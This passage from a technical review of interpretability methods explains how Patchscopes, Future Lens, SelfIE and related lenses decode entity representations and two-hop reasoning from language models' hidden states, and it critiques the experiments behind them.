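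The placeholder "x" can also affect the answer. The patch changes the state at that position only from layer 5 onwards, so the lower layers still hold the ordinary states for the letter "x". From the second generated token onwards, attention in those lower layers can bring in information about the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and it should get worse as the decoding layer gets higher.

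### Earlier methods in the same notation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already moved hidden states to unrelated prompts to test whether a single state contains information about several upcoming tokens. GPT-J completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the state at "in" to the last position of a generic prompt, such as one asking the model to say something about an unspecified subject, and checked whether the model still wrote "New York City".

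Prompts trained separately for each layer worked better than generic prompts. Each trained prompt consisted of ten vectors rather than readable words. With these prompts, the model predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 per cent of the time at the best layers, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only the preceding token. The baseline matters because the decoding run receives each earlier output token before it predicts the following one. Once "New" is in its input, the model can produce "York" with little information from the patched state.

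The result suggests that a hidden state contains some information about a multi-token name before the model has written any of it. But the test used only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Even then, accuracy for the token after next was 95 per cent when the model's confidence was above 90 per cent, but 26 per cent when it was below 30 per cent.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues show that Future Lens, both vocabulary lenses and several interventions fit their notation. In all of these cases, the decoding model is the same as the inspected model:

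| Method | Decoding prompt | Mapping function | Decoding layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | Identity | Last |
| Tuned lens | Any | Learned affine map | Last |
| Future Lens | Generic or trained | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt with noise | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Attention knockout | Source prompt | Replacement with zeros | Several |

The decoding prompt doesn't affect the logit lens or the tuned lens because the patch comes after the last layer, when only normalization and the unembedding matrix remain. The table describes the version of Future Lens that moves a state between prompts. *Patchscopes* describes Future Lens's mapping as linear, but Pal and colleagues tested linear maps as a separate method.

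Causal tracing fits the notation well, although its result is the probability of an answer rather than a text.

Attention knockout fits the Patchscopes framework less well, because setting a hidden state to zero would remove it for every later position that attends to it. Geva and colleagues left the state intact and blocked only one chosen position from attending to it. Trained probes are not Patchscopes, because they don't use a language model's later layers or vocabulary to produce their answer.

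Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation because it reveals combinations that earlier researchers hadn't tried, such as moving an unchanged hidden state to a different layer of a different prompt. They don't regard the notation itself as a contribution.

### SelfIE

At about the same time, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a very similar method, *SelfIE*, and tested it mainly on the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Their prompt is a user message of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. They replace all five placeholders with the same hidden state and let the model complete the reply.

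In the notation of *Patchscopes*, the mapping function is the identity and the decoding layer is always 3, whichever layer the state came from. Patching this early leaves few layers in which the placeholder could contaminate the answer, but it also gives the model almost all of its layers to add information. A state from one of the last layers may also be unlike anything layer 4 normally receives. Chen and colleagues suggest that patching across layers works because the residual stream gives different layers a common format, but the drift Belrose and colleagues observed means the format is only partly shared.

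SelfIE's main addition is a score for each token $t_n$ of the generated description. It compares the token's probability with and without the patched state $h$:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_n) = P(t_n \mid I, t_{<n}, h) - P(t_n \mid I, t_{<n})$$

Here $I$ is the decoding prompt and $t_{<n}$ are the tokens already written. In the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", for example, "Everest" should score highly if the state identifies the mountain, while "attraction" should score low because the preceding words make it likely even without the state.

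This helps find words that the model added only to continue its own sentence, but it doesn't show whether the hidden state already contained the information. "Madrid" could get a high score even if the state identified only Spain, because the probability of "Madrid" would still depend on the state.

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on short texts from TextWorld, which generates text-based games. Each text described a series of actions and the resulting condition of various objects. The researchers took the hidden state at an object's last mention and asked the model to choose between two descriptions of the object's condition. SelfIE was right about 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, which was similar to the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

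The state at an entity's mention therefore seems to contain some information about what has happened to the entity, as well as its identity. The lower end of the range is modest, though, since random guessing between two descriptions would be right about half the time.

### Predicting the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested Patchscopes on predicting the model's final output from an intermediate state, the task vocabulary lenses are made for. They used GPT-J, Pythia 12B and the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chat model based on the first Llama. Their decoding prompt, called the token-identity prompt, lists random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. The prompt ends in a single token, and they replace its state at a given layer with the state under examination from the same layer.

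The Patchscopes paper evaluated each method on 2,000 samples of text by checking how often its most likely token matched the model's. From layer 10 upwards, the token-identity prompt outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models. The advantage was largest in layers 18 to 22, where the paper reports gains of up to 98 per cent. Every method did poorly in the first ten layers, where the token-identity prompt was about as good as the logit lens and the tuned lens was slightly better than either.

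In Llama 2, five sets of random tokens gave similar results, so the success doesn't depend on the particular tokens chosen. A prompt with only padding and a single token did worse overall, which suggests that the examples of repetition help.

Even so, the comparison is uneven, because a state from layer 10 passes through all the remaining layers in the Patchscope but through none of them in either lens. The Patchscope's better result therefore shows that the model could often complete its prediction from that state without further access to the source text, not that the state already contained the prediction.

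This result can be consistent with attention knockout, where blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers damaged factual recall. The samples came from the Pile, a varied collection of text in which the model can predict many tokens without retrieving a fact from an earlier name. A model might complete a common phrase from one hidden state and still need to attend to "Beats Music" to name its owner.

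The baseline also differed from Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens, which was trained to minimize the KL divergence between predictions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their affine maps by minimizing the squared distance between intermediate and final hidden states. A map fitted this way can reproduce most of a vector accurately and still miss the small part that determines the most likely token, so training on the predictions might have narrowed the gap.

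The same test worked across two models of the same family. The researchers trained affine maps to transfer states from a smaller Vicuna or Pythia model to a larger one, then ran the token-identity prompt in the larger model. With the best combinations of layers, the most likely token was correct about 70 per cent of the time for Vicuna and 80 per cent for Pythia. A stronger model can therefore be used to describe the states of a weaker one, although some of the information in the description may also come from the trained map.

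### Extracting an attribute

The second experiment bears more directly on how a model represents entities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether facts about a subject can be decoded from GPT-J's hidden state at the subject's last token. They used existing sets of factual and common-sense relations, and kept only examples where GPT-J gave the right answer within 20 tokens. For each example, they sampled five Wikipedia passages that mentioned the subject. After they dropped tasks with too little data, 12 tasks with 1,453 datapoints remained.

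The decoding prompts had the form "The largest city in x" and included no examples. For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each layer to choose among the answers in its training data.

An answer from the Patchscope counted as correct if at least one decoding layer produced a text of up to 20 tokens that contained the expected answer. Each state therefore had up to 28 chances, while the probe had to rank the right answer first in its only attempt. These are the accuracies for four of the tasks, averaged over all source layers:

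| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patchscope |
| A substance's phase | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patchscope |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | Neither |
| An object's broader category | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six of the 12 tasks and the probe on one, with no significant difference on the other five. The significance tests seem to treat each layer's accuracy as a separate observation. But neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and are tested on the same examples, so these observations aren't independent, and the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

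The largest differences also reflect the probe's limits more than the content of the hidden states. Most chief executives run only one company, so those in the test set are usually missing from the probe's training data, and the probe can't name them. The probe scored zero on seven further tasks, including naming a country's capital or largest city, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left these out of the main comparison. The Patchscope averaged 67.8 per cent on largest cities.

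Tasks with only a few possible answers provide a fairer comparison, because the probe's training data can include several examples of each answer. On these tasks, the Patchscope did better than the probe at identifying the phase of a substance, but the two methods did not differ significantly on an athlete's sport or playing position.

Not needing a fixed list of answers is still an advantage, because a researcher can ask about hundreds of companies without training on examples of each chief executive.

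The Patchscope did better than the probe in the early source layers. This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' account of subject enrichment, because when a state from before the enrichment is patched into an early layer of the decoding run, that run can carry out the enrichment itself.

Accuracy fell for states from later layers, including in most of the cases where the probe did better. The researchers suggest that these states have shifted towards predicting the next word of the source text, which makes other facts harder for the model to access. Accuracy also fell when states were inserted into late layers, as expected if the placeholder interferes with longer answers. It was highest when states from early or middle layers were inserted into early or middle layers.

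### Lenses in use in 2026

Future Lens, SelfIE and Patchscopes date from 2023 and 2024, and their experiments used models released between 2021 and 2023. The methods are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers the logit lens, the tuned lens and Patchscopes alongside newer techniques. *PatchLens* describes beginners who applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B. It worked best for them when the text had a single predictable next token, and several wanted a way to test whether the model used what the lens displayed.

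Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced the number of parameters in trained lenses by limiting each map to a low-rank correction of the identity matrix. This allowed them to train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers as well as the residual stream. They also found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to see aren't necessarily the ones where an intervention changes it most, so a clear lens output is not reliable evidence that a component controls the behaviour.

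The main new method is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. Its matrix describes how a small change in a hidden state at position $t$ affects the final states at that position and later ones, $t'$, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

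The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then applies the usual normalization and unembedding. If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the method doesn't train the matrix to match the model's final predictions. It ranks tokens by how strongly the state tends to make the model write them, immediately or later in the text. This can reveal intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

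For names, the Jacobian lens has some of the same weaknesses as the older lenses. Its standard form returns only single tokens, though the paper also describes extensions to longer phrases. Its results are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In the models that Sakata and colleagues studied, mentions of different entities separated best before that depth. If other models are similar, they do much of the work of identifying an entity in layers where the Jacobian lens's output is still mostly unreadable.

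Patchscopes therefore remain useful for studying early layers, although they don't remove the noise. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses them as its main tool for tracing when different entities become decodable. Descriptions from early layers can mention a relevant entity by chance, so the study repeats each patch three times and reports results with and without a filter for spurious matches.

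## Decoding an entity layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a Patchscope to follow how a model builds a representation of an entity from the tokens of its name. They took the hidden state at the last subject token after each of the first ten layers and had a model describe it. The earliest descriptions are of something related to the last token, and later ones are usually of the person or thing the whole name refers to.

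### "Diana, Princess of Wales"

The best-known example uses Vicuna 13B, which has 40 layers, as both the inspected and the decoding model. The source prompt contained only the name. The decoding prompt gave three examples and ended in the placeholder "x". The examples paired "Syria" with "Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio" with "American actor", and "Samsung" with a longer phrase about the electronics company. The researchers replaced the state at "x" with the state from "Wales", always using the same layer for both (counting from 1).

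| Layer | Text that Vicuna wrote | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | The country Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales, the country |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" | The title Princess of Wales, but no particular holder |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" | The same title, again with no particular holder |
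| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" and more | Diana, Princess of Wales |

Vicuna wrote the middle column, and the researchers added the right-hand column manually. In two rows, the generated text doesn't fully support their interpretation. "Country in Europe" fits Wales, but it also fits many other countries and closely follows the example for Syria. The text at layer 4 defines a queen rather than a Princess of Wales. This suggests that information about a woman's royal title has reached the position of "Wales", but not that the hidden state already links the title to Wales.

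The decoding prompt can also influence the decoded text. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that Patchscopes prompts introduce their own bias, and that the most faithful interpretation is often among the ten most likely tokens rather than first. The paper corrects for this by running the decoding prompt without a patch and measuring how much the patch changes each candidate's probability. The same check would show how much of "Country in Europe" comes from the Syria example. *CaKE* (2025) uses the same three entities and describes them in full sentences, so any bias these entities cause could recur in other studies.

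### Detours through other names

Other names take stranger routes. The table gives examples from Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B, with the layers of the early descriptions in brackets:

| Name | Model | Early descriptions | First layer with the right entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will Smith" | Vicuna | Smithsonian museum (1), a rock band (2) | 3 |
| "Will Smith" | Pythia | The gun maker Smith & Wesson (1) | 2 |
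| "Dwayne Johnson" | Vicuna | Johnson & Johnson (1–2) | 3 |
| "Paris Hilton" | Vicuna | A type of pasta (1), Hilton hotels (2–4) | 5 |
| "Saturday Night Live" | Pythia | The company Live Nation (1–2) | 3 |
| "Alexander the Great" | Pythia | Great Britain (1), Wall Street (2–4) | 5 |
| "Nineteen Eighty-Four" | Pythia | Four Seasons hotels (1), the four seasons (2), a Chinese football club (3) | 4 |

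Given a hidden state from the first layer, the decoding model often just continues the last token of the name, turning "Smith" into "Smithsonian" and "Four" into "Four Seasons". Attention has had only one layer to add information from the rest of the name, so the state still behaves much like the token itself.

Descriptions from later layers take in tokens from further back. Hussein and colleagues describe this as processing the tokens in reverse order, but say the pattern needs study on a larger scale. The pattern agrees with Busigin and Pinter's results on split words, where nearby fragments also arrived first. The timing is similar too. In Llama 2 7B, the first fragment of the longer words had mostly arrived by the sixth or seventh layer, and Diana first appears in Vicuna's descriptions at the sixth layer.

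Some of the evidence for this order depends on generous interpretation. From the layer 2 hidden state for "Alexander the Great", Pythia wrote about the Wall Street Crash of 1929. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took this to mean that the state covered "the Great", as in the Great Depression. But the model may have continued "Great" with "Wall" and then "Street", which doesn't require information about "the". For "Nineteen Eighty-Four", the text from layer 3 is about a Chinese football club called "Lions". The researchers identified this as the Cangzhou Mighty Lions and concluded that the state covered "ighty-Four".

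Someone who knows the name and looks for its tokens can find them in many texts. A stricter test would give the descriptions to people who don't know the name and ask which tokens each description reflects.

### Popular and rare entities

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the pattern on more names, using the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions about entities. They kept the same decoding prompt and compared each generated name and description with a short description from Wikipedia.

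Their main score, RougeL, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has $c$ words, the generated text has $g$ words and the reference has $r$, a common version of the score is

$$P = \frac{c}{g}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{r}, \qquad \text{RougeL} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "American actor and rapper". The generated text "American actor" has two matching words and a RougeL score of 0.67. "British actor and rapper" has three and scores 0.75, despite the wrong nationality. The score also can't distinguish Will Smith from another American actor and rapper. A rise in RougeL therefore shows that the descriptions become more appropriate, but not that the state identifies one individual.

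For both Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B, the similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The trends were similar with Rouge1, which counts shared words in any order, and with a comparison of sentence embeddings, which can detect a paraphrase, so the result doesn't depend on exact wording.

Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. Vicuna may not have joined the tokens of a rare name, it may have joined them but lack information about the entity, or it may have that information but be unable to describe the entity from a single state. Typing the name into the decoding prompt in place of "x" would help separate these explanations. If Vicuna still described rare entities just as badly, the gap would mostly be due to missing information about them, not to how the model builds representations.

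### Why the scores fall after layer 5

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that placeholder contamination causes the fall. This is the interference from "x", which should grow with the decoding layer. Some of Vicuna's outputs show it. The model described Paris Hilton as a socialite and television personality at layers 5 and 6, but wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and "x is a placeholder" at layer 10. Its descriptions of Dwayne Johnson also went wrong at layer 7.

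For James Bond, the output at layer 10 mixes the two: "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". This description is wrong, but the state clearly still contains information about Bond, so a worse description at a later layer is poor evidence that the model has lost information about the entity.

Contamination varies across names and models. Vicuna still described Queen Victoria correctly at layer 10, and none of the published Pythia examples turns into a description of a variable within the first ten layers. The researchers hadn't yet measured how often contamination happens or whether a different placeholder would prevent it. They suggested patching several tokens or several layers at once as possible remedies.

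Hussein and colleagues avoided most of the problem by patching every state into the first layer of a 40-layer model, so the ordinary "x" remains in almost no layers. Another language model then scored each description for its similarity to Wikipedia's. In this version, models typically identified the entity before layer 20. However, a state from layer 10 then passes through layers 2 to 10 a second time, so the description may reflect processing that the state did not receive in the original run.

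Contamination may not explain the whole fall. Sakata and colleagues found that mentions of the same entity under different names also cluster less well in the later layers of Llama 2 7B, and that measurement involves no placeholder. But clustering was best around layer 8, so its decline probably doesn't explain why Vicuna's descriptions start to deteriorate after layer 5. In their two-way choice test with Llama 2 13B, accuracy was highest for states from layer 4, close to Vicuna's peak.

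### A larger decoding model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, again using a learned map between the two models' vectors. For both popular and rare entities, the descriptions Vicuna 13B generated from these states generally matched Wikipedia better than those Vicuna 7B generated from its own states.

This shows that the smaller model's states contain information that it doesn't express well in words, but the better descriptions may also include facts that the smaller model never learned. If its state identifies an obscure politician, the larger model could add the politician's country and party from what it learned in its own training. The larger model may also be better at writing short descriptions. A fair comparison would give both models the entities' names as text and measure how much better the larger model's descriptions are.

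Pythia showed the opposite pattern. The 6.9-billion-parameter model decoded its own states better than the 12-billion-parameter model did, and patching the smaller model's states into the larger one brought no comparable gain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be biased towards producing output at the expense of processing its input. However, because each model decoded its own states, the larger model's lower score could come from worse states or from worse decoding of equally good ones. Patching the larger model's states into the smaller one would help distinguish these explanations.

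### What the timetable dates

The Diana table does not establish that Vicuna identifies her at layer 6 and has encoded her dates and marriage by then. Comparing two neighbouring rows shows why the method supports only a narrower claim.

Let $h^5$ be the state at "Wales" after layer 5 of the source run. For the layer 5 row, the researchers insert this state into the decoding run, where layer 6 then processes it. For the layer 6 row, layer 6 processes the same state in the source run, and they insert the result. After layer 6, the state at "x" is therefore

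$$\text{layer 5 row:}\quad h^5 + a^6_{\text{decoding}} + m^6_{\text{decoding}}$$

$$\text{layer 6 row:}\quad h^5 + a^6_{\text{source}} + m^6_{\text{source}}$$

where $a^6$ and $m^6$ are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward layer. Both runs use the same weights. In the source run, attention can draw on "Diana" and "Princess", whereas in the decoding run it can draw only on Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung. The feed-forward layer runs in both cases and differs only because its input does. Apart from one more layer of possible contamination from "x", the two rows differ only in what attention could reach in layer 6.

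The timetable therefore mainly shows what attention has brought to the last token. If the text becomes specific to Diana at layer 6, attention in that layer probably brought in information that the later layers needed. The feed-forward layers from 7 to 40 still run after the patch, and they may play a large part in turning a mixture of "Diana" and "Princess of Wales" into a representation of a particular person. They could also retrieve facts about her, a process called subject enrichment.

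Her dates are even weaker evidence of early retrieval. The text at layer 6 gives her full name before "(1961-1997)". Once the model has written the name, it can process it as ordinary input and recall the years from it, so they could appear in the description even if the state at "Wales" held no facts about her.

Even the appearance of "Diana" at layer 6 needs a control, because she is probably the best-known Princess of Wales and the decoding model might produce her name from the title alone. Vicuna's output at layer 5 described a title only in general terms, which is evidence against this, but the title might be represented clearly enough at layer 6 to produce her name. Repeating the experiment with "Alexandra, Princess of Wales", who held the title from 1863 to 1901, would be a good test. If the text at layer 6 still described Diana, the model would be producing her name from the title.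 Names such as "George Washington" have the same problem, because the last word alone is enough to suggest the most famous person with that name.

A missing detail is also hard to interpret, because the state at layer 5 may already contain some information about "Diana" that is too weak to change the text. The model has to write one description or another, so a gradual increase in the evidence for Diana would look like a sudden switch once her name became more likely than the alternatives. Measuring the probability of "Diana" at each layer would show whether the change is gradual or sudden.

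What can be decoded at each layer also depends on the source prompt. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) used a similar Patchscope in *Racing Thoughts* to study at which layers the state of an ambiguous word reflects the right meaning. In one example, the model reads "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." They patched the state at "bank" from every second layer of Gemma 2 9B into three placeholder tokens at layer 3, and another model judged which meaning the resulting description expressed. When unrelated sentences surrounded the clue about fishing, the right meaning tended to appear in later layers. Likewise, a model may need more layers to identify a name in a long text than a name by itself, at least if it needs the context to work out who the name refers to.

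This delay can affect the model's answers. Lepori and colleagues found that blocking attention to the clue lowered accuracy only when they blocked it in roughly the first half of the layers. The model answered more questions correctly when they moved the ambiguous word's state from a later layer back to an earlier one in the same prompt.

The moved state passes through some layers twice, and the extra processing might have caused the improvement. To rule this out, Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment but kept the state fixed in all the layers between its new position and its original one. The improvement was similar, so it seems to come from having the right meaning available earlier. They searched for the best pair of layers separately for each pair of questions, which makes success easier, but random noise helped far less, even with many attempts.

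Keeping a state fixed could also make the entity timetable more informative. If a researcher held Diana's state constant in every layer after the patch, the feed-forward layers at that position could no longer add facts to it. Layers at later positions could still add facts there, especially once the model had written her name, so the researcher would also have to ask the model for a fact directly and look only at the first word of its answer.

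### Recovering the name itself

Descriptions are hard to score because many different texts can be right. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce an entity's whole name from the hidden state at the name's last token, which can be scored more exactly.

The researchers used sentences with labelled names from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for recognising names in text. With Pythia's tokenizer, 87 per cent of the names in the test set have at least two tokens, and the median is three. They took the state $z^{\ell}$ at the last token of each name and fed it to the same model in place of an input embedding, so no earlier layer holds a state from an ordinary placeholder token.

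After the state comes a trained vector $\theta_{\ell}$, which takes the place of written instructions. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only this vector, one for each layer, to make the correct names $e$ as likely as possible:

$$\theta_{\ell} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(z^{\ell},\,e)} \log P\!\left(e \mid z^{\ell}, \theta\right)$$

In a second version, the model also receives the text that the state came from and can copy the name from there. As a control, the researchers replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same data, always ending at the end of a word, and trained new vectors for them. These are the highest shares that a model reproduced exactly:

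| What the model had to reproduce | State only | State and original text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 32 layers, achieved the 93 per cent with states from layer 20. With the state alone, it reached 64 per cent at that layer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and states from the middle layers gave the best results. That peak comes much later than Vicuna's. The models and tasks differ, but if the placeholder caused much of the fall in Vicuna's scores, we would expect this continued improvement beyond the early layers.

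Part of the 65 per cent comes from guessing. Phi-2 reproduced 33 per cent of the names from the embedding of the last token alone, which contains no information about the tokens before it. Only 13 per cent of the names are a single token, so if Phi-2's tokenizer splits names about as often as Pythia's, the model must have guessed the missing tokens for at least 20 per cent of all the names. For example, a model that has learned to produce names from news reports may correctly guess the start of a name with a rare ending because only one well-known name ends that way. As with "Princess of Wales", a correct name doesn't prove that the state contained all of it.

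Morand and colleagues take the low score for random sequences as evidence that models have special mechanisms for entities. The control does show that the state doesn't simply contain a copy of the last three tokens. But a random sequence is also rarer than most names and harder to guess from its last token, so common phrases that aren't names, such as "as well as", would make a better comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism may extend to other meaningful units.

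Frequency had a large effect among names too. Morand and colleagues counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and found that frequency affected recovery more than the number of tokens did. A long but famous name can therefore be easier to recover than a short, obscure one. This supports the idea that models learn frequent names as units, much as Kaplan and colleagues proposed for words in a model's "inner lexicon".

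### The Entity Lens

Once trained, the vectors can produce a name from the state at any token, not just the last token of a labelled name. Morand and colleagues call this the Entity Lens. Unlike the logit lens, it can return names that are several tokens long.

They applied it to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2. At "Lights", the output is "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11, "City of Lights" again at layer 21 and "Paris" at layer 26. The same state can evidently yield both the words in the text and another name for the city, and the output doesn't progress steadily from one to the other.

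The lens tends strongly to produce a name even where there is none. It produced "U.S. News & World Report" from the embedding of the word "The", and "the United States of America" from the embedding of "of". These embeddings are the same in every text, so the names reflect the model's associations and how the vector was trained. A name in the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents that entity at that position.

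The version that also receives the original text is even harder to interpret. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", it returned "Mandelbrot" at the word "latter". Morand and colleagues conclude that the model associates "the latter" with the right person. But the lens gave the same answer from the embedding of "latter", before any layer could have connected the word with Mandelbrot, so the decoding run must have taken the name from the sentence it was given. The correct answers from later layers could also have come from that sentence, so they don't show what those states contain.

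### Does the last token hold the entity?

The model recovered far more names with the original text than without it, so Morand and colleagues argue that the last token's state doesn't generally contain the whole name. They say this challenges the common assumption that the last token holds the full meaning of an entity, and cite Meng et al. and Geva et al. as examples of work that makes this assumption.

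The gap between 64 and 93 per cent does not by itself measure what is missing from the state. When the text is available, the state only has to identify the right name, which the model can then copy. A failure without the text may also come from the decoding method rather than the state. Morand and colleagues addressed part of this objection by optimising artificial vectors until the model reproduced a chosen name from them. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so a single vector can hold enough information for the model to reproduce a name. A real state might still hold the name in a form that the decoding method cannot read.

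The failures also show that a model can identify an entity without reproducing the exact name. For "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", which is the same city, and for "Major" it wrote "John Major". Both count as errors because only an exact match is scored as correct. In other errors, the model named a different person. "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", another figure from Italian football, and the Korean name "Kim Pan Keun" became "Lee Dong-kook". In these cases the hidden state seems to indicate the kind of person but not which one, or at least the model couldn't recover which one.

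Averaging the states of all the name's tokens made the name easier to recover, raising exact matches at the embedding layer from 33 to 51 per cent. This is unsurprising, because the average contains a trace of every token. It doesn't contain their order, though, and the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The best states from the last token alone gave 64 per cent, more than the averaged embeddings, so the layers do more than add the tokens together.

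Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn the state of a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower, into the state of its country, and then generated the country's name from the result. With states from the last token, this gave the right country in up to 74 per cent of cases. Averaging and a trained linear layer both made this fact harder to recover, although both had made entities' names easier to recover.

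These results suggest that the spelling of a name is spread over its tokens, while information about the entity is more concentrated at the last one. This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL can usually still answer a factual question when the last position of the prompt has access to only the final token of the name. Their claim was about recalling facts, which requires identifying the entity but not spelling its name.

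For rare names, the hidden state at the last token seems less complete. It may identify only a type of person or place, and the model may have to attend to the earlier tokens for the exact name. A Patchscope blocks access to those tokens, so it may underestimate how well the model handles rare names in ordinary text.

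## Entities that the text describes but does not name

A text can describe an entity without naming it, as in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono" step by step, a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon. His name isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recall who performed the song rather than combine the tokens of a name. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it combines two facts, one linking "Imagine" to Lennon and the other linking Lennon to Ono. They call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts.

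A model could also go straight from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" without representing Lennon. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". They looked for evidence that models first identify the singer and then use his identity to find his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second, and the results varied with the type of relation.

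### Where the bridge entity appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to find the layer at which the bridge entity appears. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. To exclude questions that a model can answer without two steps, they tested each model on prompts with part of the question deleted. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left at least 70,000 questions per model.

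They drew two samples from these for each model, each with 172 to 656 questions. In the first, the model answered both the whole question and its first step correctly. In the second, it answered each step correctly on its own but got the whole question wrong.

The researchers took the hidden state at the end of the description, here at "Imagine", after each layer. They inserted it into every layer of a decoding run and generated three texts each time. If any of the texts gave the bridge entity, they counted the state as encoding it. They then looked for the answer in the same way at the last token of the prompt. These are the results for questions the models answered correctly, with the average layer at which each entity first appeared:

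| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity at the end of the description | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (layer 8.9) | 73% (layer 16.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (layer 7.7) | 71% (layer 16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (layer 8.9) | 74% (layer 13.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (layer 27.1) | 86% (layer 30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (layer 5.4) | 80% (layer 14.1) |
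| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (layer 5.0) | 77% (layer 13.5) |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers identify the bridge entity, the middle layers pass it to the last token, and later layers use it to find the answer. In the upper layers of all six models, feed-forward outputs promoted the predicted word more often than attention outputs did. Geva and colleagues found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL. This may be because the last position has to look up a second fact rather than just receive a finished answer, but the two studies also used different models.

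One result fits this account less well. The bridge entity is often decodable at the last token too, but in three of the six models, on average, it appears there later than the answer. In Llama 3 70B, the average layer is 35.2 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer. If a model first received "Lennon" at this position and then looked up his wife, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. However, the averages cover only successful decodings, so they may be based on different sets of questions.

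It is also unclear whether the model identifies Lennon because the prompt contains the words "the performer of". That he performed the song is one of the best-known facts about it, so subject enrichment might add him to the state at "Imagine" whatever the rest of the prompt is. Decoding the state from a prompt about the song's release date would be a useful control. If Lennon appeared just as often, the supposed first step would be ordinary enrichment of a named entity, with little contribution from "the performer of".

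A model can find the bridge entity and still answer incorrectly. Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from the end of the description for 41 to 78 per cent of the questions that the models failed. In four of the six models, it appeared somewhat later than in successful cases, by three layers in Llama 3 8B. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

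Biran and colleagues tested the transfer to the last token by blocking that token's attention to the end of the description in seven layers at a time. They also checked whether the bridge entity could be decoded at the last token or from the outputs added there. At least one of these tests detected a transfer for 78 to 97 per cent of the correctly answered questions. But if blocking attention changes the answer, the answer depended on some information from "Imagine", which could be the identity of the song rather than its performer.

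### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

The title *Hopping Too Late* refers to a possible reason for the failures. If a model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed to find his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which takes the hidden state at position $i$ from a later layer $\ell_s$ and inserts it at an earlier layer $\ell_t$ of the same prompt:

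$$h_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

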